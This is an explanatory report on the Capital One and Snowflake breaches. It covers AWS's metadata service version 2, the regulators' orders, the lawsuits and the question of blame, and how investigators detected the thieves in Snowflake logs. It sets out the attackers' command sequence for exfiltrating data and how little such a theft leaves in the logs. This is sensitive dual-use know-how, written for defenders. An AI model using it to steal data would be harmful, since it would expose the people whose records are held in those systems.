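Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, answered Wyden on 13 August. He blamed the firewall and the role's broad permissions, and argued that Amazon gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and offered its own web application firewall that could block such attacks completely. According to CRN, he also wrote that Amazon knew of no other "noteworthy" compromise of its customers through SSRF. That last claim proved weak, because Thompson alone had collected credentials from at least 200 organizations. So many customers making the same kind of mistake is close to what Wyden had asked about.

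Schmidt also promised that Amazon would scan the internet for customers' firewalls that might be misconfigured, try harder to help customers narrow their permissions, and promote its anomaly detection services in every region (quoted in O'Gara, 2019). These measures would help customers avoid or notice their own errors but would not change the metadata service.

In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. They suggested that the company's failure to protect the service against SSRF might be an unfair business practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office.

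The senators' case was mostly about what Amazon had known. They wrote that Google had offered built-in protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that security specialists had been discussing Amazon's lack of it for five years. A researcher had demonstrated the weakness publicly in 2014. In August 2018, seven months before Thompson copied the bank's files, an outside researcher emailed Amazon a warning and recommended precautions like those of Google and Microsoft, CIO Dive reported. BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach* reports that Wyden's office released the email with the letter, along with a reply in which Amazon promised to look into the issue.

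Amazon called the senators' letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further.

The 2018 email is the senators' best evidence because it described both the weakness and a remedy to Amazon before the theft. In its answer about the firewall and the permissions, Amazon explained what Capital One did wrong, but not why Amazon itself had left out a protection that its two main competitors offered.

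### How version 2 of the metadata service works

Amazon released version 2 of the metadata service in November 2019, about a month after the senators' letter. It had probably started the work before the letter, since it released matching updates to its programming tools on the same day.

The new version relies on a difference between types of web request. A browser normally sends a GET request, which asks for a page. A PUT request uploads something and is rare on ordinary websites. In version 1, one GET request was enough to obtain the role's credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the new procedure, which has four steps:

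1. A program on the server sends a PUT request to the metadata service, asking to start a session of up to six hours.
2. The service refuses if the request carries a line called X-Forwarded-For, which many proxies add when they pass on someone else's request. Otherwise it replies with a secret session token.
3. The network packets that carry this reply have a hop limit of 1. Each device that forwards a packet subtracts 1 from its limit and discards the packet if the limit reaches zero. The token can therefore reach a program on the same server, but a server that has mistakenly become a router cannot forward it to anyone else.
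4. The program sends a GET request for the role's credentials and includes the token, which works only from the server where the session began.

Amazon has since relaxed the third step for many customers. Some servers run programs in containers, which are isolated packages that can add a network hop inside the server. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends a hop limit of 2 for these servers.

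### Which attacks it stops

Version 2 is most effective against an attacker who can choose the address of a request but not its type. *IMDS Abused*, by the security company Wiz, describes an example found while looking for programs that do not normally contact the metadata service. An attacker sent documents to a web service for conversion, each with an embedded frame that pointed to the metadata service, so that the conversion program would fetch details of the server's role and put them in the finished document. But the program used a plain GET request with no token, so the metadata service rejected it. The attacker could still use the flaw to reach other internal servers, which version 2 does not protect.

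Version 2 might not have stopped Thompson. A critique on dotat.at, written on the day of the release, argued that firewalls and proxies are meant to pass on every type of request, including PUT, so the same misconfiguration would lead to the same theft. But Amazon had examined other companies' web application firewalls and reported that the vast majority did not let PUT requests through, even when misconfigured.

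The other two protections would have helped little against a firewall like Capital One's. Amazon acknowledged that web application firewalls usually do not add the X-Forwarded-For line. The hop limit does not stop the relay either, because the firewall software receives the reply on the server and sends the contents out in new packets. The PUT request is therefore the only real obstacle. Version 2 would have stopped Thompson if the bank's firewall was typical of those Amazon examined, but this is uncertain because the setting that let her in is not public.

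The same reasoning weakens the senators' comparison with Google and Microsoft, whose services require a special line of text, called a header, in each request. Amazon pointed out that web application firewalls usually pass on whatever headers the requester sent. A thief who knew about the special header could have added it. The critic on dotat.at found version 2 underwhelming but rated it equal to the competitors' protection. The critic would have preferred Amazon to put the credentials in a file on the server, where a relayed web request could not read them.

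Version 2 does not stop attackers who can run their own programs on a server, because any program there can request a session token. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study by a company that sells monitoring software, describes malware called Shai-Hulud that spreads through the software packages programmers install. It looks for several kinds of cloud credentials, including the temporary ones in the metadata service. By default, the role's credentials still work from anywhere, even though the session token works only on one server.

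### Why version 2 was optional

Amazon left version 1 switched on alongside version 2 and described the older version as "fully secure". The service was more than ten years old, and customers had programs that could send only the old kind of request. Turning version 1 off for everyone would have stopped those programs from getting credentials.

But a server gains little from version 2 while version 1 is still on. Even if all of its own programs use tokens, an attacker can send a version 1 request and get the credentials. The customer has to enforce version 2 by setting the server to refuse version 1.

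Moving off version 1 of Amazon's metadata service can take a lot of work in a large company. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) divides the work into finding the programs that still use version 1, working out which team owns each one, changing and reinstalling the programs, and only then turning version 1 off. Amazon counts the version 1 requests on each server, but on a server with many containers the count does not identify which container sent them. Amazon also labels each set of credentials with the version that issued it, so a customer can bar version 1 credentials from a particular bucket before the whole company is ready to switch.

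Amazon changed the defaults gradually, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) and, for the step in March 2024, AWS (2024):

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Amazon releases version 2 and leaves both versions on by default |
| February 2020 | Amazon starts checking that new products in its software marketplace support version 2 |
| March 2023 | A new edition of Amazon's own operating system uses version 2 by default |
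| November 2023 | Servers that customers start through the website's quick-start option accept only version 2 |
| March 2024 | Customers can make version 2 the default for all new servers in an account |
| Mid-2024 | Newly released types of server accept only version 2 by default (as planned in 2023) |

Version 2 therefore became the default in stages. The last change took effect more than four years after the release and applied only to new types of server. A customer who starts an older type may still get one that accepts both versions. This is probably why Amitai Cohen, who leads threat research at Wiz, could still say in an early 2026 interview that version 2 is "not the default" (Techzine, *Wiz sees big impact of AI on runtime security*).

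Customers can change the default for their account, but they have to do so in each region unless they use a central policy. The change does not affect existing servers. Customers can also have Amazon refuse to start any server that would accept version 1. Many will probably do neither. Cohen said that when Wiz checks customers' configurations, 80 percent have kept the default.

Even so, adoption has risen steadily. In September 2022, 7 percent of servers enforced version 2, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight*. The share reached 21 percent in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at one in two, with older servers lagging behind. Datadog gave no new figure in its November 2026 study. Its data comes from its own customers, who pay for monitoring and may be more careful than most, so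 the share among all of Amazon's customers could be lower.

Six years after Amazon released the fix, about half of the servers in Datadog's sample would still answer the kind of request that Thompson apparently used. To steal from one of them, an outsider would also need a flaw that relays requests and a role with access to something valuable.

### What the regulators required of Capital One

The OCC fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020, about 75 cents for each person whose data Thompson took. The money went to the US Treasury. The OCC (2020) imposed the fine because the bank had assessed risks poorly before moving to the cloud and had not corrected the resulting weaknesses in good time. The regulator counted efforts to notify customers in the bank's favour.

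The consent order also required the bank to submit six plans to the OCC within 90 days, covering board oversight, risk assessment, cloud operations, independent risk management, control testing and internal audit. A board committee, made up mostly of directors from outside the bank's management, had to meet at least quarterly and report on progress.

The plan for cloud operations related most closely to the theft. It had to include security controls for the edge of the bank's network, ways to find and protect sensitive customer information, and ways to prevent and detect its unauthorized disclosure outside the bank. The internal auditors had to apply the lessons of the breach and check whether management's inventory of its technology was complete.

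The OCC also required the bank, once it had submitted its risk assessment plan, to send the OCC's examiner a comprehensive assessment of the risks before making any material change to its technology. If such a rule had applied to Capital One in 2015, the bank would have had to submit an assessment before moving to the cloud.

The OCC's order did not specify what a server's role may read or which version of the metadata service the bank should use. Regulators often leave such choices to the bank because products change faster than orders. The order therefore does not show whether Capital One narrowed the firewall's role.

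The Federal Reserve issued its own cease-and-desist order at the same time but imposed no fine. The order gave Capital One's board 90 days to submit a written plan for improving risk management and the controls that protect customer data, CIO Dive reported.

Capital One responded that it had already invested heavily in its defences and made substantial progress on the orders' requirements. It had hired a new chief information security officer, Chris Betz, in April 2020. The bank also credited its pre-theft controls with securing the data before anyone could use or spread it, although those controls had not detected the theft.

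The OCC ended its order on 31 August 2022, after about two years, because it believed the bank's safety and soundness no longer required the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The Federal Reserve's order was separate, and the OCC had no power to end it. Capital One stayed in Amazon's cloud throughout. After the theft, its chief financial officer, Scott Blackley, said the company was still "all in on the cloud".

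### The $190 million settlement

People whose data Thompson had copied sued Capital One and Amazon. In June 2020 they won the right to see the forensic analysis of the breach, which the bank had tried to keep confidential. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle the case, and a federal judge in Virginia gave final approval in September 2022.

The settlement covered about 98 million people in the United States, so the fund came to less than $2 per person. Only those who filed valid claims received payments, which could cover losses and time spent dealing with the breach. Both companies denied liability and settled before trial, so no jury ruled on the senators' argument that Amazon shared the blame for the theft.

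### Logins that the changes did not affect

Version 2 protects the temporary credentials that Amazon issues to servers, but not passwords or long-lived keys, which work from any internet address unless the customer restricts them. In 2026, 37 percent of the organizations Datadog studied still had people logging in to Amazon's management website with separate user accounts instead of single sign-on, down from 45 percent in 2024. But the share of Amazon users with keys more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026.

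Amazon's changes did not affect Snowflake's own login system, and the regulators' orders applied only to Capital One. In early 2024 a company could have enforced version 2 on every server it rented from Amazon and still had a Snowflake account that anyone with one analyst's password could log in to.

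## How stolen passwords opened Snowflake customers' accounts in 2024

Connor Moucka and the others who stole data from Snowflake's customers used working usernames and passwords, which other criminals had been collecting for years. They did not have to find a badly configured server, as Thompson had. The oldest password they used still worked in 2024, although it came from a computer that an infostealer had infected in November 2020, according to *M-Trends 2025* (2025), the security firm Mandiant's annual report on the break-ins it investigates.

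### Where the passwords came from

People usually infect their own computers with an infostealer by mistake, when they open an attachment to a phishing email, visit a compromised website or install a pirated program that contains the malware. Besides saved passwords, the infostealer copies email data, cryptocurrency wallets and cookies (small files, some of which keep a user logged in to a website). Its operators spread it widely and often don't know whose computer it will reach or where that person works.

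Criminals call the resulting collections infostealer logs. They sell many on underground markets and share others openly. A log can show which websites the computer's owner used, so a thief interested in one service can search for it. Snowflake's customers log in at web addresses on Snowflake's own domain, which makes their logins easy to pick out. By searching for that domain, a thief can list possible ways into companies' databases and then decide which companies are worth robbing, much as Thompson's scan had found the weakness before she identified the victim.

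At least six infostealers stole the passwords: Vidar, RisePro, Redline, Raccoon Stealer, Lumma and Metastealer. In several cases, Mandiant traced the infection to a contractor's computer that the contractor also used for gaming and downloading pirated software. A customer's security staff had little chance of spotting malware on a computer the customer did not manage. Some browsers also copy saved passwords between a person's devices, so work passwords can end up on a home computer without anyone typing them there.

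Once an infostealer log is in circulation, nobody can take it back. A company can change a stolen password or require a second proof of identity so that the password alone no longer opens the account, but it may not know that the password has leaked.

Attackers got in with stolen credentials in 16 percent of the intrusions Mandiant observed in 2024, up from 10 percent in 2023. The share was 35 percent for intrusions into cloud systems. That figure partly reflects the Snowflake campaign, because the group that stole data from Snowflake's customers was one of the two Mandiant encountered most often in the cloud that year. Other groups also used credentials stolen by infostealers. One that Google tracks as TRIPLESTRENGTH took some of its logins from Raccoon infostealer logs, broke into cloud accounts and mined cryptocurrency there, much as Thompson had done with credentials from servers.

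### What Mandiant found in June 2024

Mandiant published its findings on the Snowflake thefts on 10 June 2024 and called the group behind them UNC5537. TechTarget reported that exposed credentials were the cause among the customers that hired Mandiant to respond. Mandiant and Snowflake also found that credentials for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the group used had already been exposed.

That percentage is a minimum, since investigators can match an account only to leaks they know about. The credentials for the remaining fifth of accounts may have come from infostealer logs that circulated privately, or from another kind of theft. Mandiant wrote that the credentials came "primarily" from infostealers, which allows for both possibilities. The figure also means that someone watching the criminal markets could, in principle, have warned the owners of about four in five accounts.

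The accounts shared three weaknesses, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. They did not require MFA. The stolen passwords still worked, and customers had not changed many of them for as long as four years. No network policy limited logins to trusted locations.

The thieves depended on all three. If a company makes its staff change their passwords every 90 days, a password stolen on a random day works for another 45 days on average, and one stolen in November 2020 stops working by the end of February 2021. The rule is weaker against an infostealer that stays on the computer, because it can copy the new password too.

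Mandiant's findings cover the customers whose accounts the thieves entered, and a stolen password alone worked only where these safeguards were missing, so the findings don't show how common the weaknesses were among Snowflake's customers in general. The 165 customers usually counted as victims are a little over 1 percent of Snowflake's current 13,000 or so, though it probably had fewer in 2024.

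Mandiant found nothing particularly novel or sophisticated in the group's methods. Nick Biasini of Talos, Cisco's security research group, wrote that companies had responded to years of advice about MFA, but urged them to "protect data with MFA, not just assets". A company can require a second proof of identity on its office network but not for the data warehouse that holds its customers' records.

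### Whether the thieves broke into Snowflake itself

For a few days it seemed possible that the attackers had breached Snowflake itself rather than relied on its customers' passwords. On Thursday 30 May 2024, the security company Mitiga said that a group was using stolen credentials to enter Snowflake accounts that lacked MFA. Snowflake then confirmed attacks on its customers but denied that its products were at fault. The next day Hudson Rock, a threat intelligence firm, reported a "massive breach" of Snowflake.

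Hudson Rock's source was the alleged thief, who had talked to the firm on the messaging service Telegram. According to TechTarget, this person said they got in through a Snowflake employee's account at ServiceNow, a service that companies use to automate office tasks, and obtained session tokens that opened customers' databases. A session token proves that a user has already logged in. A thief with valid tokens for customers' accounts would not have needed their passwords and could have bypassed MFA. Hudson Rock said that nearly 400 companies besides Ticketmaster and Santander were affected, according to SC Media's *Snowflake refutes link to Ticketmaster, Santander breaches*.

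Snowflake rejected this account and said there was no way to extract customers' credentials from its production systems. The Record reported that Hudson Rock had taken the report down by Monday 3 June, citing a letter from Snowflake's lawyers. The letter is not evidence that the report was wrong.

Snowflake did acknowledge one break-in, in which a thief used a former employee's personal credentials to enter demo accounts. Snowflake said these accounts held no sensitive data and weren't connected to its production or corporate systems. Unlike those systems, the demo accounts weren't protected by MFA or the sign-on service Okta. SC Media commented that letting an outsider reuse a former employee's credentials arguably counts as a vulnerability "in all practical terms". That is a fair criticism of Snowflake's own security, since the thief got in the same way thieves got into customers' accounts,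 but the demo account break-in doesn't explain how anyone reached the customers' data.

Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike, both working with Snowflake, found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's platform. The three companies said so in a joint statement on 2 June, and Snowflake announced on 9 July that the two firms' completed investigations had confirmed this finding. Mandiant repeated the conclusion in its 2025 report.

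The firms that found "no evidence" were working with the company under suspicion, so their finding deserves some caution, but other facts support it. A thief with tokens that bypassed MFA would have had no reason to concentrate on customers without it. If the thieves had never needed exposed credentials, it would also be a strange coincidence that four-fifths of the accounts already had them. When Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026, the Justice Department said the scheme used stolen login credentials, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers had sought out credentials for accounts that did not enforce MFA. Hudson Rock's version relied on the word of an alleged thief, who could frighten more companies into paying by claiming to have broken into Snowflake as a whole.

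Attackers have nevertheless since used the method Hudson Rock described. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they broke into software suppliers, stole access tokens and used them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. Krebs on Security reports that in one case, thieves took tokens for hundreds of online services that customers could connect to the software company Salesloft.

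### Who was to blame

Snowflake based its defence on the shared responsibility model, under which it protected the platform and customers protected their logins. But administrators could not require MFA within Snowflake, and the critics' best argument was that customers could hardly be responsible for a control they could not operate. Ofer Maor of Mitiga told CIO Dive that most companies selling online software to businesses let administrators enforce MFA. Snowflake also offered only one MFA product, a version of Cisco's Duo that it managed itself.

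Snowflake was behind the standards of the time. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had launched a campaign for products that are secure by default, with multi-factor authentication switched on from the start. By June 2024, 140 companies had signed CISA's pledge, but Snowflake did not sign until later that year. Charlie Winckless of the research company Gartner thought that the client remained accountable, but that a provider should supply secure defaults because many clients are not security specialists.

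On 9 July, 40 days after disclosing the attacks, Snowflake announced a setting that let administrators require MFA for every user. The company said it had been working on this, so the work may have begun before the thefts, but the short gap suggests that the setting was not especially hard to build.

Before July, however, customers could already set network policies, use sign-on through an outside provider, or change a four-year-old password. Any customer that used one of these protections thoroughly would have been much harder to steal from with an old infostealer log.

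The number of victims is the best reason for putting part of the blame on Snowflake. A single company that left its data warehouse open to anyone with a password would look careless, but well over a hundred did so, which makes the product's default a likely common cause. Senator Wyden made the same argument about Amazon's metadata service in 2019.

The courts have not settled whether Snowflake shares responsibility for the stolen data. In October 2024, a federal panel sent the lawsuits over the thefts to Judge Brian Morris in Montana. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs commonly allege that Snowflake and its corporate clients are jointly responsible for the information Snowflake holds. The panel expected Snowflake's security practices to be a particularly important issue in every case.

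In October 2025 Morris let much of the litigation continue. He ruled that consumers had standing to sue Snowflake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported that parents and students from the Los Angeles school district could also pursue negligence and consumer protection claims. Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025) reported that two of Snowflake's customers, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, also failed to get out of the litigation. At this stage a judge decides whether the claims are sufficient to go forward, not who was at fault. In December 2025 Morris permanently dismissed the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at the request of both sides.

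A shareholder, Samantha Smith, brought a securities case in May 2026. In her *Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), she alleges that Snowflake misled investors by implying that its customers took care of security, although its own system hindered them. She points out that in 2023 CISA had described practices like Snowflake's as "vulnerable by design". She also says that the court in the Montana litigation rejected Snowflake's argument that it had no duty to protect customers against the breach.

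The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity-Related Securities Suit Hits Cloud Data Storage Company* (2026), a commentary from a blog about company directors' liability, is skeptical of the suit. It notes that Smith filed nearly three years after the period she complains about began, and that the breach is only one of many grievances in the complaint. Even on her account, customers seem to have been largely responsible for the security failures that let the thieves in. Her claim that customers were unable to handle security is also too strong, because network policies and outside sign-on were available.

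Snowflake later spoke of a "shared destiny" with its customers, meaning a commitment to secure its platform and to help customers meet "their own security goals and responsibilities". Snowflake accepts a duty to help but leaves customers responsible for their logins, so this is less of a concession than Smith suggests.

### How many customers, and since when

The number 165 has changed its meaning since June 2024, and the date on which the thefts began has moved back by about two months:

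| Source | Customers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, June 2024 | About 165 notified as potentially exposed | 14 April 2024 or earlier |
| Montana court's page on the lawsuits | No total | About April 2024 |
| Justice Department, August 2026 | At least 165 compromised | February 2024 |

Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2024 that Snowflake and Mandiant had warned roughly 165 customers. A warning did not necessarily mean that a thief had got into the customer's account. Some journalists immediately dropped this distinction, as in Computer Weekly's headline *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. CIO Dive reported that month that at least 100 customers had actually been attacked.

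Two years later the Justice Department used the same number for customers whose data Moucka and his accomplices had compromised. In its announcement, the department also referred to "over 165 victim organizations" and a senior official to "over 150 companies and organizations", so prosecutors were giving minimums rather than an exact count. They probably started from the list of customers warned in 2024, and either confirmed nearly all of them or replaced false alarms with victims found later. It is reasonable to say that the thieves compromised at least 165 customers, but less certain that they downloaded data from every one, because a thief can get into an account without copying anything.

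The two starting dates are easier to reconcile. Mandiant said that the campaign began at least as early as 14 April, which allows for earlier logins that it had not found. Krebs on Security reports that hackers learned at the end of 2023 how much sensitive data large companies were keeping in Snowflake accounts. The group may have tried a few accounts in February and begun the main campaign in April. In the Justice Department's announcement, an official said that Moucka's arrest by Canadian authorities on 30 October came "just six months after these breaches began", which fits a main campaign that began in April. The period that prosecutors describe runs until October, but the lawsuits date the thefts to about April to June, so much of the later activity was probably extortion.

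### The blast radius compared with 2019

At Capital One, one firewall's role could list more than 700 buckets and copy the contents of at least some of them. In 2024 the thieves usually used a person's login, which gave them access to every table that the person's role could read. For some users, that included whole databases. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*, a working username and password with a high level of access was all the thieves needed to take the data.

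Narrower permissions would have helped Capital One more than they would have helped many of Snowflake's customers, because Capital One's firewall did not need access to credit card applications, while analysts often need access to whole tables.

In 2019, Thompson took data from at least 30 organizations, but Capital One accounted for most of the people known to be affected. The 2024 group took billions of records from Snowflake customers. Even 2 billion would average about 12 million for each of 165 customers, though the losses were very uneven. AT&T alone lost call and text records of more than 100 million people.

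Stolen logins could expose even more data if they came from a contractor. Each role that Thompson used belonged to one organization, whose staff could in principle see and limit what it reached. A contractor's laptop may hold logins for several clients, and Mandiant warns that one infected device can give a thief access to all of their systems. Each client controls only its own permissions, so none can see how much a thief could reach from that laptop.

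## How the data was queried, packed and downloaded from Snowflake

Once logged in, the thieves copied tables with the commands Snowflake's instructions give for an ordinary export. Mandiant saw them run similar commands in many customers' accounts. On 10 June 2024 it published the sequence, which CyberMaterial's *UNC5537* reproduces. A week later Mandiant (2024) released a guide to help customers search their Snowflake logs for signs of the thieves. The guide added an early step to the sequence, checking permissions, and described what investigators had found in the logs.

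### The commands in order

Snowflake's users give their instructions in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The thieves needed seven kinds of command:

1. SHOW GRANTS lists what a user or role may do. Administrators run it when a colleague cannot open a table. The thieves ran it to learn which tables the stolen login could read.
2. SHOW TABLES lists the tables in an account's databases. A new analyst uses it to find the right table, and the thieves used it to find tables worth stealing.
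3. SELECT * returns every column of a table. Analysts often type it to see what a table contains. The thieves used it to download individual tables.
4. LIST shows the files in a stage, so people normally run it to check that an export has worked. The thieves used it to look for existing stages before they created their own.
5. CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE makes a storage area that Snowflake deletes when the user's session ends. This saves an ordinary user from having to clean up, and it did the same for the thieves.
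6. COPY INTO can write a table's rows into files in a stage. The thieves compressed the files in a common format, GZIP, to make them smaller.
7. GET downloads the files from the stage to a folder on the user's computer.

Snowflake tells customers to export a table in almost the same way, by copying it into a stage, listing the files and downloading them with GET. The compression was also normal. Snowflake compresses exported files with GZIP by default, according to the Spark By Examples tutorial *Download Snowflake table to local WINDOWS*.

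The copying step runs on computing power that the customer rents from Snowflake, so the victims paid for packing their own stolen data, as Thompson's victims had paid for her mining. Snowflake's *GET* explains that the GET command, used for the last step, downloads ten files at a time by default and up to 99 if the user asks. The command doesn't work from the worksheets in Snowflake's web interface, so a thief who had logged in through a browser needed another program to download the files.

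### The programs

The thieves mostly used software that Snowflake's customers also use. They often got in through Snowflake's web interface or SnowSQL, its command-line program. They also used DBeaver Ultimate, a program for browsing and querying databases.

The exception was a reconnaissance utility that Mandiant calls FROSTBITE. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that FROSTBITE listed users, current roles, internet addresses, session numbers and the names of organizations. It had versions for the programming platforms .NET and Java, each of which connected through Snowflake's driver for that platform. Mandiant had not recovered a complete sample when it published its report, according to The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims*, so FROSTBITE may have had other functions.

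In one case that Mandiant investigated, the thieves explored the account with DBeaver, ran more specific queries with a Java program, and did the large downloads with SnowSQL. The Java program may have been FROSTBITE, though Mandiant's guide does not identify it.

The thieves mostly connected through two commercial VPN services, Mullvad and Private Internet Access. They took the data out through servers rented from Alexhost, a Moldovan company, and kept copies with several other hosting companies and the storage service MEGA. Renting servers meant they didn't have to download terabytes over a home internet connection, as Thompson apparently did.

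### What each step leaves in the logs

Snowflake records the commands that users run. According to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view*, each entry contains the text of the command, the user and role, the start and end times, whether the command succeeded, and counts of rows and bytes. Customers can search these entries for a year.

The user's internet address is in the login history, not the query record, and a third record, of sessions, lists the program and operating system. Each command has a session number and each session belongs to a login, so an investigator can combine the three. The investigator might find that an analyst's account exported the customer table at three in the morning, from a VPN address, using a program the analyst had never used before.

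A temporary stage is deleted along with its files, but Snowflake keeps a list of every stage that ever existed in an account, including when each was created and deleted. For stages in outside storage, the list also includes the address. The customer can't open the deleted files, but can find the name of the table they came from in the text of the COPY INTO command.

GET leaves weaker evidence. Snowflake warns that a GET command logged as successful shows only that Snowflake received authorization to go ahead with the transfer, not that the files arrived.

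Queries can also take up to 45 minutes to appear in the one-year query record, which is good for investigating a theft afterward. Snowflake's *Account Usage* gives a maximum delay of two hours for most records of this type and three hours for some. A second way to look up queries has no such delay but covers only the past seven days. It is better for catching a theft in progress, if a program checks it every few minutes.

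### What investigators saw

Mandiant's guide describes multiple cases in which the thieves ran many SHOW GRANTS commands for individual users shortly before they took data. An administrator may run a few of these commands in a day, so a burst of them from an analyst's account is unusual.

The number of different tables that the stolen accounts opened also rose sharply. Most people use the same few tables every day, but a thief who doesn't know the database has to look at many. Mandiant recommends counting tables because an account has more of them than databases, so the jump is easier to see. It also recommends comparing each day with that user's own average:

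rate = (today's count / average daily count) × 100

Suppose an analyst normally opens 8 tables a day and a thief using the same login opens 240. The rate is 3,000 percent of normal. On the same day, an automatic reporting program opens 2,300 tables instead of its usual 2,000, a rate of 115 percent. The program would look more suspicious if only the absolute increases were considered, because it opened 300 more tables than usual and the thief opened 232 more than the analyst normally does.

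Mandiant also saw several thousand duplicate queries from the thieves on three separate days. A script that the thieves restarted each day would produce this pattern, but Mandiant offers no explanation. It advises investigators to look for such repeats by internet address, not user name, because the account's real owner may also run recurring queries. To do that, investigators must already know which addresses the thieves used. Pernet reported that Snowflake published a list of almost 300 suspicious addresses. Customers could therefore run this search once they had been warned, but it would have been of little use for discovering the theft.

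All of these searches also pick up a lot of harmless activity. When Mandiant looked for unusually slow queries, two programs produced most of the results, and removing them cut the list from about 60,000 entries to around 500. Backup jobs use the same staging and copying commands as the thieves did. Even the name SnowSQL was a poor clue on its own, since Mandiant found that uncompromised accounts had been using it in early 2023.

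Program names were more useful for FROSTBITE and DBeaver Ultimate, and Snowflake gave customers a query that searched for both. But some entries in the session record contained only "C:\Program", which Mandiant thought might be a shortened path to DBeaver on a Windows computer. A search for "DBeaver" would have missed these entries. A thief could presumably also rename a program.

On 31 May 2024, the day after Snowflake confirmed the attacks, Mitiga (2024) was already advising customers to watch for this kind of behaviour by looking for users who opened an unusual number of databases or connected with a program they rarely used. Neither test requires knowing the thieves' IP addresses. But Mandiant's patterns come from a limited number of investigations into accounts that it knew or suspected thieves had entered, so they don't show how many false alarms the same tests would raise in an ordinary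 week.

### Why investigators dropped the byte counts

Measuring how much data each user takes out seems simpler. Snowflake's query record has a field for this, which the company describes as the "volume of data sent over the network". Mandiant originally planned to include a section on spikes in network traffic in its guide.

Mandiant dropped that analysis after examining the data and talking to Snowflake. The bytes-sent field and other figures that appeared to measure network traffic were "not entirely accurate", and Mandiant told investigators not to use them when reporting to a client how much data thieves had taken. The only network tests it still considered reliable looked for failed logins and password guessing. Those tests are poorly suited to detecting a thief who has the right password, although someone trying years-old stolen passwords would probably get some wrong.

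This was a serious gap for the victims. A company that has lost data wants to know how much, and the obvious number in its logs could not answer the question. It is also a problem for any alarm based on volume. Let *b* be the number of bytes that actually leave, and let *e* be the logged number divided by the actual one. An alarm set to go off when the log shows more than *T* bytes really goes off when:

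*b* > *T* / *e*

If the alarm threshold is 100 gigabytes and the log shows only a fifth of the true amount (*e* = 0.2), a thief can take 500 gigabytes before the alarm goes off. If the log shows double the true amount (*e* = 2), a harmless export of just over 50 gigabytes will trigger the alarm. These values are invented because Mandiant's guide does not give the size or direction of the error.

If the error *e* were always the same, a customer could cancel it out by comparing each user with their own past. This would not work if the error depended on the program or the type of command, because the thieves used programs and commands that the account's owner might never have used. Mandiant did not rule out searching the field for hints. A very large jump may still justify calling the account's owner, but a customer cannot conclude from a small number that little data left.

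Some of the alternatives have faults too. Mandiant suggested that the number of rows a query produces could help identify theft, but Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view (Account Usage)* warns that this count can be too high because it may include rows that Snowflake deleted while reorganizing its storage. Another log, described in Snowflake's *DATA_TRANSFER_HISTORY view*, covers data sent to another cloud provider's network or another region, so a download to a server rented from a small hosting company may not appear in it.

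The better counts come from earlier in the process. Snowflake records how many rows an export command writes into files and how many rows a query writes into its result, and it recommends the second count for queries. An alarm needs both because the thieves sometimes took tables directly with SELECT, without using a stage. These counts can overstate a theft because they include data that was prepared for download but never left. Counting at this point helps an alarm, though, because the count rises before the files are downloaded.

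Row count is a rough measure of size, because one row may hold a phone number and another a long document. Nightly backups also export far more rows than most thieves do, so the alarm has to compare each account with its own history, as with the count of tables. A thief could still stay below the limit by taking a little every day.

### A one-terabyte table

An example shows how little a large export leaves behind. Suppose a thief finds a table with 2 billion rows, each of which takes up 500 bytes as text. The whole table comes to 1 terabyte. Tables compress well when their values repeat, as dates, cities and product names do, so assume that GZIP reduces the files to a fifth of their size, or 200 gigabytes. On a rented server with a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the download takes:

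(200 × 10⁹ × 8) / 10⁹ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Compression | Size of the files | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 2 h 13 min | 22 h 13 min |
| 3 to 1 | 333 GB | 44 min | 7 h 24 min |
| 5 to 1 | 200 GB | 27 min | 4 h 27 min |
| 10 to 1 | 100 GB | 13 min | 2 h 13 min |

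Snowflake also needs time to write the files, which depends on how much computing power the customer has rented. Assume 15 minutes. If the thief wastes no time, the night looks like this in the logs:

| Time | Action | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Login | User, internet address, program |
| 02:03 | SHOW GRANTS | The name of the user or role |
| 02:04 | SHOW TABLES | The command |
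| 02:06 | SELECT, for a few sample rows | The table's name and a small row count |
| 02:08 | LIST | The command |
| 02:09 | CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE | The command, and a lasting entry in the list of stages |
| 02:10 to 02:25 | COPY INTO | The table's name and 2 billion exported rows |
| 02:25 to 02:52 | GET | The command, marked as successful once Snowflake has authorization to go ahead |

The thief has taken a terabyte with seven commands. With the login and the entry for the stage, the theft leaves nine log entries. A user who exported a hundred-row table the same way would also leave nine, and the clearest difference between the two sets would be the row count for COPY INTO.

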